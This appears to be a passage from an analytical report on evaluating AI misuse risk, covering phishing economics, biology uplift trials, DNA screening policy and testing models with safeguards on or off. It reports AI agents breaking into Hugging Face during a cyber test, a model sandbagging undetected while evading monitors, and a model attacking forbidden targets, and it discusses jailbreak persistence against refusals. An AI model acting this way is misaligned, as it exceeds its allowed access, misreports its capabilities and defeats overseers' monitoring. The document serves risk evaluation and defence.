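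### Can cheap volume make up for low success?

An attacker whose messages succeed less often can send more of them, just as an attacker can make repeated attempts on a network. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when it targets large audiences. In their model, a successful attack is worth $136, and in the middle case 2.35% of clicks lead to one. Each AI-written email then brings in $1.72 on average and costs about 14 cents, of which 9 cents pays for a minute of the attacker's time at Russian wages.

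This calculation includes spam filters only as a cost of one cent per email, for replacing web domains that filters have started to block. It otherwise assumes that the 54% click rate holds for every email sent. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs to target about 10,000 people to recover the $16,120 cost of building the tool. By the same figures, the attacker would need to target more than 500,000 people if a filter stopped 90% of the emails, and at 95% each email would cost more than it brought in.

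This conclusion depends on each email taking a minute of human time. A fully automated attacker would pay about 5 cents per email and still profit if the filter blocked 95% of them. The filter would have to block about 97% to make the attack unprofitable, and cheaper models would raise that threshold.

The amount a scammer can steal from each victim matters even more. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. The average loss of about $33,000 would pay for over 200,000 emails at 14 cents each. Losses on this scale also show that existing outside defences let through a great deal of fraud, whether or not it uses AI.

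However, the most lucrative frauds need more than an email. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that senior specialists take over to extract the money, because this stage requires improvisation and mistakes are expensive. If AI built trust with ten times as many victims, those specialists would soon have more than they could handle, unless AI took over their job too. The interviewees also said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI. In Greenberg's article, the researchers add that scam compounds sometimes collect ransoms for those workers, which gives the compounds another reason not to automate.

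## How do safeguards and DNA screening change verdicts on biological risk?

To make a dangerous virus with an AI's help, someone would have to get past the model's safeguards and DNA synthesis screening, and have enough skill to do the laboratory work. In February 2026, two research teams published studies of how much AI helps novices with biology, one in a laboratory and the other at a computer. The models' safeguards differed between the two studies, and neither required participants to order DNA from a company that might refuse. The numbers on screening are expert forecasts.

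### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 77 could use the internet and the newest large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the materials were low-risk.

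The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
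| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row covers four people with AI and five without. The p-value is 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this good for the AI group would occur about three times in four.

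The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI helped people complete the core tasks, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The uncertainty range for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

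Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pools all five tasks. It suggests that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps in the last four tasks. An early lead in a task carries over into its later steps, because everyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four. Chance could therefore produce such a lopsided result more easily than if the steps were independent. Using their model, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

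AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA to join, the models often suggested the wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

These results also matter for risk models that multiply the success rates of separate steps. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus and at joining DNA were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did, which suggests that the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks. Righetti's risk model allows for this overlap, but only four or five people per group completed all three tasks, which is too few to measure it.

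Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, using either an AI model or only the internet. The pilot had about ten participants, too few to measure uplift precisely, and was mainly useful for showing how to run such a study.

### What the laboratory supplied

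Hong and colleagues state that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". A *safety classifier* is a separate filter that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Switching it off does not remove the refusals that developers train into the model. Parry, Williams and colleagues write more narrowly, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The trial therefore falls between "off" and "weakened" on the three-point scale for safeguards.

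The remaining refusals probably made little difference, because the tasks were harmless and resembled ordinary laboratory training. Ethical trials use safe tasks, which makes safeguards hard to measure because classifiers screen for requests that seem dangerous. If the researchers had left the classifiers on and seen the same results, that might have been because there was nothing to block.

The study bypassed outside defences, such as DNA order screening, by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory, cells, chemicals, ready-made pieces of DNA, and a service that checked the DNA they assembled. A real attacker would have to find and pay for all of this, obtain DNA from a supplier that might screen the order, and avoid attracting attention.

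Hong and colleagues' trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. They warn against concluding that a successful participant could do any of this without more expertise or resources. The trial may also have missed some uplift, because an AI might help people plan and equip a laboratory, which participants did not have to do.

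Supplying the DNA made sense because only four or five people per group succeeded even with it, and screening that stopped most participants would have left almost no successes to compare.

The result is fairly reassuring about novices using chatbots from mid-2025. About 95% of the AI group did not complete the core tasks, even with the classifiers off and the materials provided free. Someone who also had to obtain the materials would probably have done worse in the same eight weeks.

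The results offer little reassurance beyond that. Hong and colleagues say they may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. In an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, trial co-author Righetti argues that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although pictures might have helped the models identify what was going wrong. Four new leading models also came out during the trial, so its results were becoming dated before data collection ended.

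### Eight sets of tasks at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much more uplift. (*In silico* means on a computer, and *dual-use* knowledge can be used for good or harm.) They gave 57 novices eight sets of tasks. Six were sets of questions, many about laboratory problems, and the other two were programming tasks and a long virology exercise. The longest took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

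AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
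| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The comparison with experts is uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to an hour and a half. Comparing novices who used AI with novices who didn't is fairer, and the AI users did better on seven of the eight task sets. On many of the task sets, the AI models alone did better than novices using them, so people who learn to use the models well might gain more.

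The exception was the long virology exercise, where AI made no difference. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given all participants the key research paper, which left less for the AI to contribute. They also report that some models refused to help with the exercise, and that they accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. This is the one task set where safeguards may have visibly reduced the benefit of AI, but the supplied paper and the missing instructions could also explain the result.

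According to Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations.

The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence for uplift. Language models searched participants' free-text notes for signs of difficulty. The instructions for these notes covered when participants had felt stuck and when the AI had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not mention refusals. Someone who got past a refusal by rewording the question might not have thought it worth writing down. According to the paper's abstract, these participants "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim than that they mentioned none.

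The measure of refusals also looks unreliable, because it showed no significant difference between the responses of people with AI and the control group, who had no AI to refuse them. Either refusals were very rare or the notes were a poor way of finding them.

The safeguards may not have been typical either. Participants used the researchers' own platform, where the protections may have differed from those in the companies' apps. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under a stricter safety standard, came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Many of the tasks were also exam questions, which may be less likely to trigger safeguards than requests from someone planning an attack.

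The uplift figure does not depend on these notes. Novices still got enough help to more than triple their accuracy, whatever safeguards were active.

### Why comparing the two studies does not measure safeguards

AI did not measurably help people finish the core laboratory tasks in the study with classifiers off, but it more than tripled participants' accuracy in the study with safeguards on. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things, not because safeguards make AI more useful to an attacker.

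| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | On, through the researchers' platform |
| Task | Handling cells, DNA and a harmless virus | Answering questions, programming and planning |
| Main outcome | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Time available | About 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Models | All leading models from three companies, including GPT-5 near the end | A changing selection, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
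| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, some with experience of testing AI models |
| DNA supplier's checks | None | None |

The most important difference is probably the task. An AI can answer a question directly, but someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the advice by hand and notice when something goes wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question.

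Neither study can show what would have happened under the other safeguard setting. In the computer study, novices using AI reached 17% accuracy with safeguards on. If the safeguards blocked none of AI's benefit, accuracy would also have been 17% without them. But the published results are equally consistent with safeguards that blocked half of the benefit, in which case accuracy without them would have been about 29%.

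Like RAND's cyber trial, both studies lacked a third group using the same AI under the other safeguard setting. A trial with that third group would also need tasks that resemble dangerous requests closely enough to trigger the safeguards without teaching anyone anything dangerous.

A laboratory trial of this kind would have to be large. If 5% of people succeeded with safeguards on and 10% with them off, the researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Righetti puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million. Most of that cost was fixed, and adding another AI model is straightforward, but recruiting and supervising hundreds more people would not be. A computer study would be easier because more people succeed at the tasks.

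### What experts expect from safeguards and screening together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then revised their estimates for various scenarios. One scenario assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Another also assumed that AI companies keep their models' weights private and guard against attempts to get around refusals, and that major economies require DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

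| Scenario | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

AI raises the median by 0.95 percentage points, and the protections lower it by 0.85 points, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, or about two-thirds of the total risk. An evaluator who assumed neither protection would conclude that this AI had roughly quadrupled the risk, while one who assumed both would conclude it had raised the risk by a third.

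The nine-tenths figure is only a rough guide, because the median expert in one scenario may not be the median expert in another. The following invented example has three experts whose medians match the real ones.

| Invented expert | Baseline | With AI | With AI and protections | Share of increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 74% |
| B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| C | 0.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 50% |
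| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.4% | 50% |

Subtracting the medians again gives nine-tenths, but two of the three experts think the protections remove only half of the increase, and none thinks they remove nine-tenths. To find out what the real experts think, we would need to calculate the share of the increase that each expert thinks the protections remove, then take the median of those shares.

The 0.4% figure is also for both protections together, so it does not show how much screening would achieve if model safeguards failed. A government would need to know this if someone stole a capable model or its developer published the weights.

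These figures are informed guesses, and most of the people who made them were wrong about how soon AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. They did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that o3 had done it by April 2025. The median expert had said that this would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%.

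### How the laboratory trial changed the forecasts

Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%.

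Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate among 65 of the forecasters fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

This fall is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. We also can't substitute the 0.2% for the 0.3% baseline in the survey of 46 experts, because both the people and the event were different.

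The forecasters also said what they would conclude from other possible results.

| Share of novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The estimates rise almost in a straight line, by about 0.2 percentage points for every ten-percentage-point increase in novices' laboratory success. If no novice could do the work, the same line would put the risk at about 0.2%. Some of that would come from laboratory accidents, which also count as human-caused in the survey, and some presumably from people with training. Because of this remaining risk, a tenfold rise in novices' success raises the forecast risk only about fourfold.

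These scenarios changed only the trial's result. Forecasters presumably made their own assumptions about everything else, including how many DNA companies would be screening orders in 2028.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

DNA companies screen orders by comparing them with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the mid-2000s, when private organisations developed screening software for DNA companies to use voluntarily. (DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids.)

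Under a 2024 US government framework for DNA synthesis screening, scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements, according to ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes its main terms. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding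 immediately and become ineligible for up to five years.

The new policy also changes who judges the screening. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the old system relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. Under the new one, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

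The policy takes effect in phases and will not be fully in force until October 2027. Even then, it will not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but no federal rule requires it.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, cites two more limits raised by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy applies only within the United States, and its rules for DNA-making machines cover new models but not the many already in use. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but does not require them to.

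Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, that could extend DNA screening to all US suppliers. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and is with the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Scientists, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in June, in a letter that the biotechnology magazine GEN published as *Open Letter* (2026).

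The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand also have screening initiatives, which Hopkins (2026) discusses in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

Wide screening coverage is still a goal. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for the laboratory trial. They strongly support screening but warn that technical advances could make it less robust than they had hoped.

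The experts' 0.4% therefore describes conditions that do not yet exist, and an evaluator who uses it today is counting defences that are not yet law. The figure assumes that major economies require DNA companies to screen, but the US policy covers only federally funded buyers. It also assumes that the most capable models all have private weights, which no law requires.

The 1.25% does not describe present conditions either, because some DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily and leading AI developers already have safeguards. If AI did enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' answers suggest that the yearly risk under today's partial defences would be between 0.4% and 1.25%, but they do not show where in that range.

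NIST may provide better evidence on screening. It is due to test screening systems and suppliers by trying to find their weaknesses, and the results could replace some of the experts' guesswork with measured detection rates. But NIST's duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University says in 王's report that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

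## When should a model's own safeguards be switched off for the test?

The two biology studies ran their models with safeguards in different states, and neither could show what would have happened in the other state. A tester who can test only one state has to choose between turning the safeguards off to measure what the model can do and leaving them on to measure how much of that ability an ordinary customer can reach.

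### What a safeguards-off model is

Developers build safeguards in layers, and a tester can remove some and keep others. For Astra, OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model, separate classifiers that check its use, and later reviews that detect misuse and act against it. A tester can turn a classifier off, but removing the refusals may require a second version of the model that hardly ever refuses. A *safeguards-off test* uses a model without its refusals, its classifiers or both.

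The term can therefore cover quite different models. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the classifiers were off, but the models could still refuse. To measure how well Astra writes attack code, OpenAI used the access it gives vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which it describes as "not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue is a real service that has fewer restrictions than the default but still has some.

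Some protections should stay on whatever the test is for. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the monitored work. Isolation and monitoring protect the outside world from the test, and they need not change the score if they intervene only when an agent goes beyond its task.

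### Reasons to test without safeguards

Refusals can hide a model's ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 60% of the tasks in a test and solves 80% of the rest. It scores 32%, the same as a model that refuses nothing and solves 32% of the tasks. If the refusals later fail, the first model would solve 80% of the tasks for an attacker, while the second would still solve 32%. Evaluators can only distinguish the two models by testing them without refusals.

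Even then, a low score is less reliable than a high one, because a model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors.

The safeguards may disappear if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights, and a test with the safeguards on does not cover that situation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore treats the security of the weights separately from the safeguards on the service.

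Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) exempts certain trusted users from the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. In a plan published in 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed vetting such users on how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is, to make up for the weaker filters. A test with the classifiers off is close to a test of the product these users have, which is also what an attacker would get by taking over one of their accounts.

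### Reasons not to treat the result as the product's risk

Most users never use a model with its safeguards switched off. If a company reports that its model can plan an attack under that condition, a reader may conclude that any subscriber can now get such a plan, but the test did not examine whether subscribers can.

A verdict that ignores safeguards also gives developers no reason to improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse in 41% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 8.5% for Astra. A test with safeguards switched off would not have shown this improvement. If regulators and customers looked only at such tests, the developer could improve its standing only by making the model less capable or letting fewer people use it.

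Restricting access to a model can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. If an evaluation overstated the danger, the resulting limits would harm those organisations unnecessarily.

If an evaluation relies on the result with safeguards on, a developer could improve the score by training the model to refuse requests that resemble the test questions, without making the model any harder to misuse in other ways.

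### Is protection needed, and is it enough?

The dispute mostly goes away if the two tests are used to answer different questions. Testing with the safeguards off shows whether the model needs protection. If it cannot do the dangerous task even without safeguards, weak safeguards do little harm. If it can, the developer needs a second test, with the safeguards on and people trying to defeat them, to find out whether the protection is enough. A release decision needs both results, because a model that fails at the dangerous task with its safeguards on may be harmless, or may be able to cause serious harm if a single filter breaks.

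OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra followed this order. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level. It tightened security around the model, paused work that did not meet the new rules and expanded its tests of the safeguards. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, partly because the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days later, after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

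An outsider cannot check that judgement from the numbers OpenAI published on 1 September. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known flaws. It refused 91.5% of the jailbreak requests. These are different tasks, so multiplying 100% by 8.5% would not show how often an ordinary customer could get working attack code. Rerunning the ExploitBench tasks with the default safeguards would measure this directly.

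The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to a comparison on one task. After reviewing the incident, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented it. This is useful evidence about one incident, but it is the developer's yes-or-no judgement and doesn't provide a failure rate.

An improvement on the previous model also doesn't show that the protection is enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to deciding how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. Comparing a 91.5% refusal rate with that level is much more informative than comparing it with an older model's 59%.

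Evaluators can estimate a model's results with and without safeguards from the same runs. When OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, it kept the safeguards in "observation-only mode", so they could not interfere. (GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.) A test of misuse could work the same way. Suppose the model succeeds in 60 of 100 attacks, and a log shows that the filters would have stopped 54 of those successes. The success rate is then 60% with the filters off and 6% with them on. The 6% would understate the success rate of a determined attacker, who would try something else after being blocked. The method also cannot isolate the effect of trained refusals, because they act inside the model.

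### What the companies' rules and the EU code require

The frameworks of the three largest American developers all distinguish what a model can do from what remains possible once safeguards are in place, but they differ in how firmly they call for testing capabilities on a model that does not refuse.

| | Is protection needed? | Is it enough? | What about the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Test a version that almost never refuses, with the best settings and supporting software | A Safeguards Report covers the routes to harm, how well each safeguard works and the remaining risk | Testers should train the model further if OpenAI plans to release the weights |
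| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Assess "inherent risk", meaning what the model could contribute to without mitigations | Assess "residual risk", including how well the safeguards resist attack and how wide the release is | Each critical level has a recommended standard of security |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A Risk Report sets out the evidence on capabilities | The same report assesses the risk left after mitigations | The standards it recommends to the industry cover theft as well as ordinary use |

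OpenAI is the most explicit that testers should use a model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what attackers might later get the model to do. In the corresponding part of its framework, Google mentions supporting software, computing power and "other augmentations".

That difference matters because Google accepts the risk without assessing the safeguards if the first assessment finds that a model is below every threshold. If refusals hid the model's ability in the first assessment, the safeguards assessment would never take place. A rule like OpenAI's guards against this.

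Anthropic considers capabilities and mitigations together when judging risk and reports the result in one document, as it did in its first Risk Report under the new policy. It publishes this document every three to six months rather than with every release, although a significantly more capable model triggers a separate analysis. A combined judgement is closer to what a reader wants to know, but the reader can check it only if the report also assesses capabilities and mitigations separately.

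OpenAI's 2025 safety rules required the company to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Astra was the first model to test that requirement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now revising the rules, most of which date back to 2023. The new version is meant to bring together the safeguards used in training and in deployment, which differ. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolation during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public has it. The meaning of "safeguards on" therefore also depends on the stage at which the test takes place.

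The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses the same issues for developers that sign it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. OpenAI first compares a model's capabilities with a series of risk tiers. It then judges the risk that remains with safeguards in place and adds a safety margin. If the result is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protection.

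The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Theft of the weights and failure of a filter are obvious examples. The safeguards-off result shows how much harm could follow from either, so it is useful even to a company that is confident in its safeguards.

### When safeguards partly fail

An attacker who keeps trying after being refused falls between the "off" and "fully present" conditions and needs a separate test, as the following example shows. The refusal rates are OpenAI's, 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.5% for the newer Astra, but the other numbers are invented. An attacker who gets an answer succeeds 40% of the time with Sol and 80% of the time with Astra. Each request has an independent chance of getting through, and the attacker needs only one answer.

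| Requests the attacker makes | Success with the older model | Success with the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 5 | 37% | 29% |
| 10 | 40% | 47% |
| Safeguards off | 40% | 80% |

The newer model is safer than the older one against someone who gives up before the eighth request, but more dangerous against someone who keeps trying. A developer that reported only refusal rates would call the newer model a clear improvement, while one that reported only the results with safeguards off would call it twice as dangerous.

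Real requests are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests and gives its monitors more context, so a persistent attacker may find each attempt harder than the last. But a method that has worked once may keep working until the developer notices and blocks it. In that case, the chance of getting through rises from 8.5% to nearly 100% for every later request.

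A test of weakened safeguards should therefore measure effort. It could record what a refusal rate leaves out: how many requests and hours a person needed to get real help, how skilled that person was, and whether the developer would have closed the account by then.

Which requests get past the safeguards also matters. Suppose an attack has two steps. An attacker working alone completes the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time, and an AI's help raises these rates to 100% and 50%.

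| What the safeguards block | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Help with the first step | 45% |
| Help with the second step | 5% |
| Everything | 4.5% |

Both partial safeguards block half of the requests, but one removes almost all of the AI's benefit and the other removes very little. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to identify the steps that hold attackers back most and focus on withholding help with those.

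### Models that anyone can download

An evaluator cannot assume any safeguards for an open-weight model. The developer has no control over who runs the model, so it cannot monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the model after discovering a problem. When AISI tested recent open-weight models, their built-in refusals were barely an obstacle.

Testing an open-weight model with its safeguards off also involves more than it does for a closed model. Someone with the weights can train the model on new material to make it better at a particular task, and testing only the published version would miss that improvement. This is why OpenAI would include such training in its tests before releasing weights.

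AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the range evidence weaker because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

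AISI tested only cyber abilities and warns against drawing conclusions about others. In biology, for example, the gap could be quite different.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much, on tasks that both always solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker on The Last Ones, so its low price does not make up for its lack of skill in a long attack. But on short tasks, an attacker using it can try far more targets for the same money.

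### From a test result to a forecast

Testing a closed model with its safeguards off shows what someone who stole it could do with it today. If open-weight models continue to lag closed models by four to seven months, the result also shows what anyone will be able to do once that time has passed.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out on 3 September 2026 and broke into Zero Energy with its safeguards off. With a lag of four to seven months, a freely available model that could do the same would appear between January and April 2027. If the lag went back to ten months, the date would be July. A company whose network resembles Zero Energy could use the earlier date as a deadline to have someone watching its alerts.

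An earlier case suggests that such forecasts can be too late. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, so the same arithmetic gives a forecast of August at the earliest. But by July, the joint British and American assessment had led to the conclusion that attacks on weakly defended company networks were no longer limited to a few closed models.

The forecast could also be wrong in the other direction. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Forecasting a constant lag also means assuming that developers will keep publishing weights at each new level of ability, but they might choose to stop, or a government might stop them. If someone steals a closed model, the lag for that model is zero.

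The lag before free models catch up with closed ones also limits how long a safeguards-on result stays useful. A closed model's refusal may stop an attack while no free model can do the same thing, but once one can, the refusal mostly sends the attacker elsewhere. The closed model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what existing tools already allow, is then small even if its safeguards are poor.

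Developers can try to justify weaker protection by arguing that other models already pose similar risks, and their frameworks treat this argument differently. Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after another developer releases a comparable system without them, but only if it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than that developer. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others have already made possible.

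Anthropic's commitment matters most to people outside the companies. A hospital facing an attacker with a capable free model is in just as much danger even though every closed model adds little to the risk. The safeguards-off result is the relevant one for the hospital, whose safety depends on its own defences.

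## Which defender world should an evaluator assume?

A hospital can inspect its own servers and plan around what it finds, but an AI developer or a government has to make an assumption about thousands of hospitals, banks and small firms whose defences vary widely. Tests, company rules and official statements are currently based on five different defender worlds.

| Defender world | A typical target | Who uses it or argues for it |
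|---|---|---|
| No defences | A simulated network with no protective software | AISI, in its first two cyber ranges |
| The weakest targets that matter | A clinic with a server it can no longer update | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its warnings to badly protected organisations |
| Defences as they typically are today | A firm that installs patches within weeks and reads its alerts in office hours | Murray and colleagues, in their cyber risk models |
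| Best practice | A bank with current patches, multi-factor login and a round-the-clock security team | OpenAI and Meta, in their cyber thresholds |
| Defences after defenders adopt AI | A network whose AI agents find and repair its weaknesses | The NCSC, in its plans for national cyber defence |

### No defences, and the weakest targets that matter

A test without defences costs little and is easy to repeat, so it is useful for deciding whether to pay for a harder one. Its success rate does not describe any real organisation, but readers may apply it to one anyway. AISI, for example, used results from undefended ranges to draw a conclusion about weakly defended systems. That inference is reasonable if weak defences barely slow an attacker, but less sound if a single basic alert, read by someone, would have ended most of the runs.

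An evaluator who assumes the weakest targets must first say which targets matter. Some machines still have their factory passwords, and we learn almost nothing from a model's success against them. A clinic or water company with poor security matters more, because many people depend on it and cannot protect themselves if it fails.

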